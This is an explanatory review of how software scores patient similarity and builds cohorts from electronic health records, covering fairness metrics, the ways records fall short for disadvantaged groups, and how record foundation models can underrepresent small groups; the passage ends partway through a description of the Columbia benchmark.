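# Patient similarity and cohort membership from electronic health records: fairness and subgroup performance

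## What it means to find similar patients and assign them to a cohort

Patient similarity analysis uses software to score how alike two patients are. Cohort identification is the related task of finding the patients who belong to a cohort, a set of patients who share a condition, a history or some other feature. Both draw mainly on the electronic health record, a health system's dated record of each patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs, procedures, visits and notes. This software can work well on average but badly for a subgroup, a part of the patient population that differs from the rest in race, sex, age, income, insurance, disease or some combination of these.

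Doctors compared similar patients long before software did. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, gives the example of a kidney specialist whose patient has rising creatinine, a blood marker of failing kidneys. The specialist recalls earlier patients with similar illnesses and kidney function, and considers which of them developed acute kidney injury and why. Software makes the same comparison across thousands or millions of records.

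### What a record holds

A health record contains coded entries, which a computer can count, and free text, which it has to interpret. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, compared the two in the records of 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners. The median patient had 33 coded events and 35 notes. The researchers used language software to extract medical concepts from the notes, then looked for coded entries with similar meanings. Only 13% of the concepts in the notes had one, while 42% of the coded concepts also appeared in the notes. Many uncoded concepts are minor, so the 13% figure doesn't measure lost diagnoses, but even among conditions mentioned in the notes, only 36% had a coded counterpart.

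The balance between codes and notes varies by illness. A typical depression visit produced one coded event and 15 concepts in the notes, while a typical diabetes visit produced six coded events and 12 concepts. A tool that reads only codes therefore has much more information for diabetes than for depression. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Patient Similarities via a Deep Architecture with Medical Concept Embedding* that an entry exists only if the patient made a visit. Neither codes nor notes cover the time a patient stayed away, so two equally ill people can have very unequal records.

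### What cohorts are for

Much of the demand for finding similar patients comes from research. *Patient Similarity Analysis with Longitudinal Health Data* (Allam, Dittberner and colleagues, 2020) reviews 125 papers from 1995 to 2019 and sorts their aims into building cohorts, discovering common paths through a disease, and predicting outcomes for an individual. Prediction was the fastest-growing of the three aims.

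Clinical trials also need cohorts, and filling them is slow. Only about 7% of adults with cancer enrol in treatment studies, according to *Translating evidence into practice*, and coordinators still check records by hand, partly because symptoms and other key details are in the notes. *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, from the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes a randomised test of a language model that screens records for trial eligibility. Researchers split 4,476 patients between screening by the model, followed by a short staff review, and manual screening. Screening with the model identified 458 eligible patients and led to 35 enrolments, compared with 284 and 19 for manual screening. The researchers found no significant difference in race, gender or ethnicity between the two groups of enrolled patients. This is weak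 reassurance, because only 54 patients enrolled in total and the comparison leaves out eligible patients whom the screening missed.

Another use is to look for people with an undiagnosed disease. For hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, the study protocol *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* gives an average delay of about 20 years between first symptoms and diagnosis. *Abstracts of the 14th C1-inhibitor Deficiency and Angioedema Workshop* (2025) includes a completed search for hereditary angioedema, an inherited disorder that causes repeated swelling. Doctors searched free text for terms such as recurrent skin swelling, abdominal pain and low C4 (a blood protein). The search returned 2,689 patients, of whom 95 already had the diagnosis. After the doctors excluded everyone with another explanation, three patients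 with unexplained symptoms remained.

Clinicians can also use similar patients to guide care directly. Epic, a large American supplier of record software, runs a pooled dataset that covers 310 million patients, according to its *Cosmos* page. Its Best Care Choices tool shows a clinician how similar patients responded to the treatments the clinician is considering. Look-Alikes, meant for very rare or unexplained conditions, connects the clinician with colleagues who may have treated a similar patient.

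### The chain from record to use

These uses share a sequence of steps: record, representation, similarity measure, neighbours or clusters, cohort boundary, use. Some systems skip steps, but a study at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, went through all of them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) started from the records of 1,522 heart cases.

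They first needed a patient representation, a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding) that a model computes to summarise a record. They took a language model that already handled clinical text and trained it further to predict, from one day of data, whether a child would stay more than three days. This training used a large set of American hospital records and then their own. Because the vectors come from that model, they reflect whatever bears on length of stay. A model trained to predict something else would have produced different vectors, and so different "similar" children.

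A similarity measure is a formula that scores how alike two representations are. Rigny and colleagues used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between vectors x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Dai, Zhu and Liu (2020), in *Patient similarity*, list the usual alternatives. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. The Jaccard coefficient, for patients whose records are sets of codes, divides the number of codes that both have by the number that at least one has. The choice of measure matters for patients with few recorded codes. If one patient has three codes, and all three appear among another patient's thirty, their Jaccard score is 3/30, or 0.1, though nothing in the two records conflicts.

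Software can use similarity scores to find a patient's nearest neighbours, the k patients whose representations score as most similar, or to divide all patients into clusters. The London team did both. Clustering gave three groups of 84, 139 and 74 children, and average length of stay differed significantly between only one pair of groups. For nearest neighbours, mean cosine similarity was 0.724 for the single closest match and 0.720 across the ten closest, so the score barely distinguished the best match from the rest. Although the model had been trained to predict length of stay, the closest match fell into the same length-of-stay category (short or long) only 48% of the time, about the rate expected from a coin toss.

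Assigning patients to a cohort also requires a rule for who counts as similar enough. Dai and colleagues describe two common rules, a fixed cut-off on the similarity score and a fixed number of patients, k. A fixed k always returns k patients, even for someone who has no real peers in the data, while a fixed cut-off may return nobody. Designers can also add conditions. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* (Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on Norway's spine surgery registry that shows a patient weighing an operation how the 50 most similar past patients fared after a year. The tool considers only patients of the same sex, within five years of age and within five points on the disability score, and then ranks them by distance. The distances were evenly spread across sociodemographic subgroups, which is a good sign. However, the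 registry leaves out patients who cannot consent because of a language barrier, so the finding for language groups applies only to those who could enrol.

The last step is using the similar cases. In London, intensive-care clinicians received three similar past cases for each of 25 admissions and rated their usefulness from 0 to 10. The mean rating was 4.23 on the day of admission and 4.41 two weeks later, with standard deviations above 2 both times. Clinicians who knew these children well found the cases only moderately useful, and the rise in ratings is far too small to mean much.

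Many recent systems take their representations from a record foundation model, a large model pretrained on many patients' unlabelled records and reused for many tasks. Zheng objects that the neighbours such a model finds for a patient form an unaudited group with no clinical label or known size, and that clinicians cannot add or remove members. Zheng also objects that a single embedding fixes a single notion of similarity. For a 75-year-old on diuretics, the best comparison group for predicting kidney injury may not be the best one for predicting heart failure. Zheng argues for a new design but does not test it with experiments. A scoping review, *Uncovering the Understanding of the Concept of Patient Similarity in Cancer Research*, reaches a similar view of similarity, concluding that what counts as similar varies with the research aim, the method and the available data.

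### Hand-written rules and learned similarity

A phenotype definition is a rule or model that decides from the record whether a patient has a given condition. A hand-written definition sets the criteria for the cohort directly, for example by including anyone with a certain diagnosis code, a certain drug and a test result above some value. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule, but it doesn't always give enough detail to apply. Wiley, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) note in *PhenoFit* that a diabetes rule calling for "any abnormal hemoglobin A1c" (a measure of blood sugar) leaves each hospital to choose its own threshold. They cite reviews that found 66 algorithms for asthma and 30 for heart failure, which don't always select clinically equivalent patients. Several of the heart-failure algorithms require that the heart pump out less than 40% of its blood with each beat, so they can find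 only one subtype of the disease.

Rules that search text miss some patients, however long the list of search terms, because physicians word the same symptom differently. *Proactive identification of rare diseases* acknowledges this limitation in its search for angioedema.

Learned similarity replaces the list with patterns from data. Zhu and colleagues borrowed a method from language processing, where a model places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They treated a patient's history as a paragraph and each medical event as a word, which gives a vector for every event, and then trained a network to score pairs of patients. Dai and colleagues describe a related approach that learns from clinicians. Doctors label patients as alike or unlike, and the software adjusts a matrix P in the distance

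d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ P (x − y))

until patients with the same label lie close together and the others lie far apart. In effect P holds the weight that doctors give to each feature and to combinations of features. What nobody wrote down can still count, which is the attraction. The price is a boundary that nobody can read off the page, and a need for examples that rare diseases seldom supply.

Some systems fall in between. *Reimagining care of people living with rare diseases with artificial intelligence* describes software for detecting a rare inherited deficiency of an enzyme that makes neurotransmitters. The software searched clinical notes for early signs such as low muscle tone and delayed development, then ranked patients by similarity to a typical case. In retrospect, it could have flagged confirmed or likely cases years earlier. Such a ranking presumably works best for patients with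 a typical presentation.

### Measuring how good a cohort is

Scoring a cohort requires a reference standard, the best available judgement of who truly has the condition, usually made by clinicians reviewing charts. In an invented population of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model includes | 800 | 450 | 1,250 |
| Model leaves out | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
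| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model includes: 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of included patients who have the condition: 800 of 1,250, or 64%. Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose the model is applied to a subgroup of 1,000 people, of whom only 20 have the condition, and its error rates stay the same. It finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly includes 49 others, which is still 5% of the people without the condition. Sensitivity is still 80%, but precision falls to 25%.

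Precision also depends on the reference standard. Wiley and colleagues cite heart-attack algorithms with a precision of 94.6% under one set of expert criteria and 65.3% under another. Whether to prioritize precision or sensitivity depends on the cohort's purpose. They recommend high precision for a trial that will mail invitations to everyone on the list, so that letters don't reach people without the disease, and high sensitivity for a rare disease, where the list will be short enough for staff to remove false positives by hand.

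Many models give each patient a score or a predicted risk, and someone then sets a threshold above which patients are included in the cohort. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random case scores above a random non-case, so it does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed rates. For example, 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome.

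A model can have a high AUROC but poor calibration. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same, but no woman's risk would reach the 10% at which surgeons often recommend advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues argue for setting such thresholds on medical grounds. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour.

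### Three criteria of fairness

The subgroup gap is the difference in any of these measures between subgroups. Developers seldom look for it. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites a systematic review in which only 5% of studies that used machine learning for phenotyping assessed fairness. Most work on fairness in health compares groups, and three criteria recur. In these criteria, D = 1 if the model includes a patient, Y = 1 if the patient has the condition, and a and b are two subgroups.

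Equal selection rates, or statistical parity, means that the model includes the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | a) = P(D = 1 | b)

Equal sensitivity, or equal opportunity, means that patients who have the condition are equally likely to get in:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, b)

Equal precision, or predictive parity, means that inclusion is equally good evidence of the condition in both groups:

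P(Y = 1 | D = 1, a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, b)

Equal selection rates suit few medical cohorts. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women, so a model that selected the same proportion of men and women would misclassify patients of one sex or both. The small subgroup in the worked example meets equal sensitivity but fails the other two criteria. In general, the three criteria cannot all hold at once when the condition is more common in one group.

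Gao and colleagues also describe individual fairness, under which similar patients should receive similar predictions. Applying this criterion requires a similarity measure, so one cannot use it to validate that measure.

### Exclusion and mismatch

One way cohort assignment can harm patients is by excluding them from a cohort where they belong. An eligible heart-failure patient may never be called about a trial, or a person with angioedema may remain undiagnosed. Research suffers too, because a study then describes the disease only as it appears in the patients who were included. Sensitivity calculated for each subgroup measures exclusion directly, provided that the reference standard covers patients the model left out.

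The other harm is mismatch: the software compares a patient with people who are not really alike, and a clinician may then act on their outcomes. Precision measures this error when cohort membership has a yes-or-no answer. A list of nearest neighbours often has no such answer, so researchers have to ask clinicians whether the patients are alike. Zelina (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, had three clinical experts help validate similarity scores, with medical history, diagnosis and treatment type as separate contexts. Separating them is sensible because two patients can share a diagnosis and have little else in common. Mismatch is also harder to notice. A missing patient may eventually turn up in another clinic, but poor matches look the same as good ones in a list.

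Both harms are more likely to affect small groups, and a group can be small in the data because of who its members are, what illness they have, or both. Rigny and colleagues note that children make up 21% of the UK population while paediatrics receives 3–4% of the healthcare research budget, and that childhood heart diseases are individually rare and highly variable. A child with Ebstein's anomaly, a rare malformation of a heart valve, is in a minority by age in most medical data and by diagnosis among children with heart disease. If software matches such a child badly, a comparison by age alone may make the problem seem due to the child's age when it is really due to the rarity of the disease.

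## Why some patients' records hold less

A health record documents a patient's contact with health care, so its length and content depend on how easily the patient can reach care as well as on how ill they are. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data* that the date on a diabetes code is the day a physician made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began.

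Illness makes records longer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, and compared the healthiest with those in the fourth class of the anaesthetists' scale of physical health, who have life-threatening disease. The sicker patients had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days and drug orders on 6.85 times as many. A short record alone therefore doesn't show whether a patient is well or is ill and couldn't get care.

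### How the gaps arise

The simplest cause is fewer visits. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that education, insurance, mobility and distance to a hospital all affect how people use care. People with poor access may wait longer before seeking help and avoid preventive check-ups. Without these check-ups, their records lack routine results from before an illness, which would provide a baseline for detecting a decline.

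Even a patient who visits regularly may go undiagnosed. Medical studies have often concentrated on people thought to be at highest risk, such as men for cardiovascular disease and autism, or people with lighter skin for skin cancer. Guidelines based on those studies may not prompt a doctor to order the relevant test for anyone else. Jeanselme and colleagues note that a doctor's expectations can have the same effect. A doctor who considers a disease unlikely in a certain kind of patient may never order the test that would detect it, and the record then doesn't show that the disease was missed.

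Undertreatment leaves a gap in a patient's record even when the diagnosis is recorded. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, cite research in which minority patients reported more pain and more disability from it than White patients, but were more likely to receive inadequate treatment. Software that judged severity by prescriptions would group these patients with people in less pain. For the same reason, past spending on a patient is a poor measure of how much care the patient needs.

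Some of a patient's information may be in another institution's files. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (Parsons, Girwar and colleagues, 2026) cites an American study in which about 45% of diagnoses appeared in insurance claims but not in health records. An insurer's claims can cover several providers, whereas many care settings do not share records with one another, according to *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023). The 45% figure is an overall average, so it doesn't show which patients' records are missing the most, but people who rely on several clinics and emergency departments are likely to be among them. Each institution would then hold only part of their history, which makes them look healthier than they are.

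Notes hold much that codes lack and could help fill these gaps, but their wording differs by race. Velichkovska and colleagues cite a study in which Black patients were 2.5 times as likely as White patients to have at least one negative descriptor, a word or phrase that portrays the patient unfavourably, in their records. A model trained on notes cannot easily separate what a clinician observed from how the clinician felt about the patient. Clinicians also leave things out. Interviews for *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* revealed that some clinicians were uncomfortable asking people with HIV about their social circumstances, and that records lacked standard fields for the answers.

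### Faulty measurement: the pulse oximeter

A record can also be complete but inaccurate. A pulse oximeter, which clips onto a fingertip, estimates arterial oxygen saturation from how much red and infrared light the tissue absorbs. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models that the National Health Service in England had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. They compared 11,018 oximeter readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units with laboratory analysis of arterial blood drawn at the same time. Many earlier studies used race as a proxy for skin tone, but this team measured skin tone directly with a spectrophotometer.

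Oximeter readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin, depending on the device. Differences this small matter because clinical decisions depend on cut-offs, and the home scheme told patients to seek medical help at 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the devices still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin. These patients were all on ventilators, so the rates at home may differ. *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* describes research on adults in hospital with COVID-19, in which low oxygen missed by the oximeter was more common in Black patients. Clinicians also took a median of one hour longer to recognise that Black patients were eligible for treatment.

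The error then passes into any model that uses the readings. Velichkovska and colleagues matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, and trained models to predict race from vital signs. A model using oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate reached an AUROC of 0.72. Replacing the oximeter readings with arterial measurements lowered the AUROC to 0.60. Deleting the race field therefore doesn't remove race from the data. Two patients with the same recorded saturation may also differ in how much oxygen their blood carries, but a similarity measure would count them as alike.

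### What a missing test means

Doctors order tests for a reason, so the absence of a test also carries information. Statisticians call this informative missingness. Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that, after adjustment for age, sex and race, simply having a test predicted three-year survival for 233 of 272 laboratory tests. Patients who had the test were less likely to survive in 211 cases and more likely in 22, which included tests typical of routine check-ups, such as cholesterol. Timing also mattered. Doctors seldom test someone at 4 am unless they are worried, and patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm (93.0%).

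A model can use this signal, but the signal depends on doctors' habits, which may differ between groups. Suppose an invented disease affects 10% of people in each of two groups, a and b. Doctors order the test for 10% of healthy people in both groups. Among people with the disease, they order it for 80% in group a but only 40% in group b. If Y = 1 means that a person has the disease and R = 0 means that the record contains no test, then

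P(Y = 1 | R = 0, a) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

P(Y = 1 | R = 0, b) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 6.9%

An untested person in group b is nearly three times as likely to be ill as an untested person in group a. A model that treats a missing test result the same way in both groups will underestimate the risk for untested people in group b.

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, recruited mainly through community health centres. White participants who reported a family history of colorectal cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing the disease within ten years. Among Black participants, a reported family history was not associated with higher odds (an odds ratio of 0.98). Black participants were less likely to report a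 family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to answer that they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although their cancer rate was slightly higher. The absence of a reported family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black participant, and a model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. These answers came from a survey, but Jeanselme and colleagues cite evidence that family history is also missing more often from Black patients' records. A model can learn that a blank means different things for different racial groups only if it has data on race, which some records lack.

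Many models need a value in every field, so developers fill the gaps, which is called imputation. The usual methods assume that values are missing by chance, or for reasons that other recorded variables explain. They can fail if the missing value itself influenced whether anyone measured it, and developers cannot rule this out from the recorded data alone. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review in which 65% of papers on clinical machine learning mentioned missing data but fewer than 10% stated their assumptions about it.

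Filling a group's gaps with that group's own average is a common precaution, but it can produce larger errors than using the average across all patients. Suppose doctors test only the 20 sickest patients in a group of 100, and their results average 140, while the other 80 would average 90. Filling the gaps with the group's recorded average gives those 80 patients values that are 50 points too high on average. If everyone in another group of 900 had the test and averaged 100, the recorded average across both groups would be about 101, which is much closer to 90. In other situations the group average would be the better choice. Jeanselme and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell from the observed data which method is better. In simulations and in real intensive-care data, methods with similar overall performance produced different gaps between groups, and none was consistently the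 fairest.

### Who gets into the data at all

Researchers often keep only patients with plenty of data, which in practice means frequent attenders. This can make groups appear to differ when they don't, because attendance is affected by both illness and access to care. A variable that two others influence in this way is called a collider.

Weiskopf and colleagues illustrate the problem with gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which they assume to be unrelated. Among 10,000 invented patients, the risk ratio is 1.0, meaning gout makes no difference to the risk of arthritis. Among the 1,427 who attend the rheumatology clinic, it is 0.11, as if gout protected against arthritis. This is because gout is itself a reason to attend the clinic, whereas patients without it are probably there for something else, often arthritis.

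The same thing can happen with income. In an invented population, a disease affects 10% of both better-off and poorer people. Among better-off people, 80% of the ill and 40% of the well attend care often, compared with 60% of the ill and 10% of the well among poorer people.

| | Better-off | Poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ill | 500 (10%) | 500 (10%) |
| Ill and attending often | 400 | 300 |
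| Well and attending often | 1,800 | 450 |
| Share of frequent attenders who are ill | 18% | 40% |

In a study restricted to frequent attenders, poorer people would appear more than twice as likely to have the disease. This is because illness doubles attendance among better-off people (from 40% to 80%) but multiplies it by six among poorer people (from 10% to 60%). The odds ratio among frequent attenders is therefore 6/2 = 3, although the true value is 1. The odds ratio would be correct if illness raised attendance by the same factor in both groups. The restriction also excludes 200 of the 500 poorer people who are ill, compared with 100 of the 500 better-off people who are ill.

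Most demonstrations of collider bias use invented or simulated data, but *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* documents it in a modern record system through a study of obesity, diabetes and torn shoulder tendons. The problem may arise whenever patients enter a study through a scan prompted by their symptoms.

Patients who see a rheumatologist are more likely to have a properly coded gout diagnosis, so selecting a cohort by that code partly selects for people who could get to a specialist. Weiskopf and colleagues warn that statistical adjustment cannot correct for this kind of selection. They suggest drawing patients from primary care, where attendance depends less on having a particular disease, or from health systems that provide comprehensive care to all their members.

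### Thinner records and worse predictions: childhood asthma

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota examined whether incomplete records are associated with worse predictions. They took two models that predict whether a child with asthma will have an attack within a year and compared the models' errors by socioeconomic status. Because records seldom include income, they estimated status from public data on the value, floor area, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms of each child's home. They classified children in the lowest quarter of this index as low status.

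Low-status children's records had more gaps. Among the children used for training, asthma severity was missing for 41% of low-status children and 24% of the others, and smoking exposure was missing for 73% and 38%. Undiagnosed asthma was also slightly more common among low-status children (12% against 9.8%), though the counts were small.

The researchers measured errors with the balanced error rate, the average of the share of true cases that a model misses and the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. Random guessing scores 0.5. One model scored 0.53 for low-status children and 0.39 for the others, a ratio of 1.35. The other model's ratio was 1.25. Most of the difference came from missed attacks.

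However, the test group contained only 15 low-status children, eight of whom had an attack, and the first model caught three of them. If it had caught one more, the ratio would have fallen from 1.35 to about 1.19, below the 1.25 that the researchers treated as meaningful. The same model's ratio between boys and girls was larger, at 1.75. The study shows that gaps and errors occur in the same group, but not that the gaps cause the errors.

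Later findings are mixed. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that all but one of the dementia prediction models had higher balanced error rates at lower socioeconomic status in two cohorts. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, models predicted childhood obesity slightly better for African American children and children on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Less complete records are a plausible cause of poor predictions, but they don't always lead to them.

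### Looking for bias feature by feature

A recorded diagnosis can mean different things in different groups, and an overall score can hide this. Parsons and colleagues looked for such differences in the 2016 records of 112,872 patients of Dutch general practitioners, linked to national statistics on income, wealth and migration background. They compared patients of Dutch background with patients who were born in one of ten non-Western countries or had a parent from one. Patients in the non-Western group (16% of the total) were more likely to have low socioeconomic status (28.5% against 8.0%) but visited their practitioner slightly more often, so fewer visits cannot explain any gap between the groups.

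The models predicted whether a patient would be admitted to hospital the following year. About 10% of patients were admitted. One model used 32 groups of diagnoses, and another used 81 groups based on prescriptions. Both also included age, sex and socioeconomic status.

| Model input | Patients | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Dutch | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| Diagnoses | Non-Western | 65.1% | 18.7% |
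| Prescriptions | Dutch | 61.6% | 20.6% |
| Prescriptions | Non-Western | 59.8% | 19.5% |

The gaps in overall performance are under two percentage points, so a comparison of that alone would probably stop here. Parsons and colleagues then fit a separate diagnosis model to each group and compared the weights. They also used Shapley values, which divide a prediction or an error among the features that contributed to it.

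Cancer was less common in the non-Western records (2.6% against 5.6%), but it was a much stronger predictor of hospital admission there. A single model for all patients should therefore underestimate the risk of non-Western patients with cancer and miss more of their admissions. Yet cancer contributed less to missed admissions in this group than among Dutch patients. Its rarity probably explains part of this, though Parsons and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it. They suggest that lower participation in cancer screening leads to later diagnosis, so the same code indicates more advanced disease. They could not test this because the data did not include cancer stage.

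Unstable chronic disease had almost the same weight in both groups (0.520 for Dutch patients and 0.515 for non-Western patients), but it contributed heavily to the difference in missed admissions. It was also less common in the non-Western patients' records (11.6% against 14.6%). Those patients were almost four years younger on average, so they may really have had less chronic disease, but doctors may also have failed to diagnose or code it.

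These findings are leads for investigation, not proof of bias. The models were weak, since roughly four in five of the patients they flagged were not hospitalized. The non-Western category also covers people from ten countries and groups migrants with their Dutch-born children. A hospital can do little with a 1.6-point gap in sensitivity, but the method identifies a cancer code that may stand for different stages of disease, which the hospital can check against patients' charts.

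## How a record becomes a vector, and what is lost for small groups

Parsons and colleagues could question the cancer code because their models kept it as a named feature with its own weight. A record foundation model combines the same code with thousands of others into several hundred unnamed numbers, which makes it much harder to spot a code that means different things in different groups. The software turns each record into a sequence of tokens, trains a model to predict parts of such sequences, and keeps the model's internal state as the patient representation. Each step can lose information about small groups.

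### From entries to tokens

A model can read only tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Comet, a family of record models from Epic, is a useful example because its developers published their full method. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a vocabulary of 7,105 tokens. A patient's sequence opens with tokens for sex, race, age and the year the record starts. Visits, diagnoses, test results, drug orders and procedures follow in order of time, with other tokens marking the time between them. A diagnosis takes one to three tokens, from the general category to the specific detail, so a rare subtype shares its first token with more common related diagnoses. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the tenth of all results that contains the value.

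Some information is lost at this step, before training. Comet's vocabulary covers only the 1,500 most common procedures. These make up 97.3% of procedure entries, but an operation that only patients with a rare condition undergo is likely to be left out. Sorting results into tenths hides extremes, because a value higher than 99.9% of results gets the same token as one higher than 91%. The models take in at most 8,192 tokens at once, and the software drops the oldest part of a longer history, including the opening tokens for sex and race. Comet doesn't use clinical notes. Its developers also kept only adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years, which leaves out children and many people who struggle to reach a clinic.

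### What the model learns to predict

Pretraining needs no separate labels because the model learns to predict parts of the record itself. In masked prediction, the model learns to fill in hidden events using the events before and after them. In next-event prediction, which Comet uses, the model receives the history up to some point and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In time-to-event prediction, the model estimates how soon an event will appear in the patient's record. MOTOR, the best-known model of this type, does this for about 8,000 medical codes.

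After pretraining, researchers feed a patient's record into the model and use its internal state, often 768 numbers, as the patient representation. *EHR2Path* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2025) converts a hospital record to text and explicitly compresses each section, up to 5,000 tokens long, into eight vectors. During training, the part of the model that predicts the next hour of the record can use only those vectors, so they come to hold little besides what helps that prediction.

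These models predict the next entry in the record, which is not quite the same as the next change in the patient's health. Pellegrini and colleagues acknowledge that their model learns a hospital's habits of measuring and documenting along with the course of the illness. If doctors seldom order a certain test for a group of undertested patients, like those in the previous section, predicting that no test will follow is accurate and improves the model's score.

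### What the loss counts

The loss is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. For next-event prediction, let x(i, t) be the t-th token in patient i's record and N the total number of predicted tokens. Then

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p( x(i, t+1) | x(i, 1), …, x(i, t) )

The penalty for each token depends on the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. It is 0 for a probability of 1, about 2.3 for 1 in 10 and about 9.2 for 1 in 10,000. Every token in the data counts equally, so the same sum can be regrouped by code:

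L = Σ_c f_c × L_c

Here f_c is the share of all tokens that are code c, and L_c is the average penalty where c is the right answer.

A code for a rare diagnosis might occur once in each of 0.1% of records. Comet's records average 1,278 tokens, so f_c would be 0.001/1,278, or less than one in a million. If the model learned to give the code a thousand times more probability wherever it occurs, the penalty at those points would fall by 6.9, and L would fall by about 0.0000054. If a token for a routine blood test appears ten times in every record, raising its probability by a tenth of one per cent lowers L by about 0.0000078. This tiny improvement in predicting a routine test therefore lowers L more than learning to anticipate the rare diagnosis.

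A group's share of the loss follows the same logic. If 3% of patients belong to a group and their records are as long as everyone else's, they supply 3% of the loss. If their records are half as long, they supply 1.5%. This does little harm where the group's illnesses unfold as they do in other people, since the majority's records then teach the model what it needs. The harm comes where the group differs. Suppose that after a certain recorded history, 20% of the majority go on to a hospital admission, but 60% of the small group do. If nothing in the sequence tells the groups apart, the prediction with the lowest loss is the overall rate:

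0.97 × 20% + 0.03 × 60% = 21.2%

A single predicted rate for both groups is nearly right for the majority but about a third of the true risk for the small group. If a token such as race distinguishes the groups, the model can learn both rates, but doing so lowers the average loss at that point by only about 2%.

The other objectives don't escape this. Masked prediction usually applies the same penalty to the hidden tokens. MOTOR's objective includes a term for every one of its codes at each prediction, which sounds more even-handed. But if a code occurs at a constant rate λ over a period of length u, its term is

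λu − δ log λ

where δ is 1 if the code appears and 0 if it doesn't. For a rare code δ is almost always 0 and λ is tiny, so its terms add up to very little.

Models may still be able to learn about rare conditions. Comet's training set covers 106 million patients, so even 0.1% of them is 106,000 records, which is plenty to learn from if the model is large enough. A rare diagnosis code is also an input that the model uses to predict later events. Many of those events are common tests and drugs, which count in the loss as usual, so a disease followed by a distinctive pattern of common events can shape the representation even though its own code adds little to the loss. Developers can also change the weighting, as Pellegrini and colleagues did by sampling their million training examples so that moments with rare events came up more often.

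### The Columbia benchmark

*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of how much small groups lose in practice. The team at Columbia University pretrained six record models from scratch on the records of 6.7 million patients of its medical center in New York, and again on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston hospital. All six had about 120 million parameters and produced vectors of 768 numbers. Two were trained with masked prediction, three with next-event prediction, and one, MOTOR, with time-to-event prediction.

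Three of the 14 tasks at Columbia concerned hospital stays (death, a stay of more than a week, readmission within 30 days), and the other 11 were to predict which patients already at risk of a condition would be diagnosed with it. For each task, the researchers froze the pretrained model and fitted a logistic regression to its vectors, using up to 100,000 labelled records. They compared the results with those of the best of four conventional models, which used counts and simple summaries of the events in each record.

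To measure fairness, they calculated the AUROC of each group g and of everyone outside it, and took the largest difference:

Δ = max over g of | AUROC(g) − AUROC(not g) |

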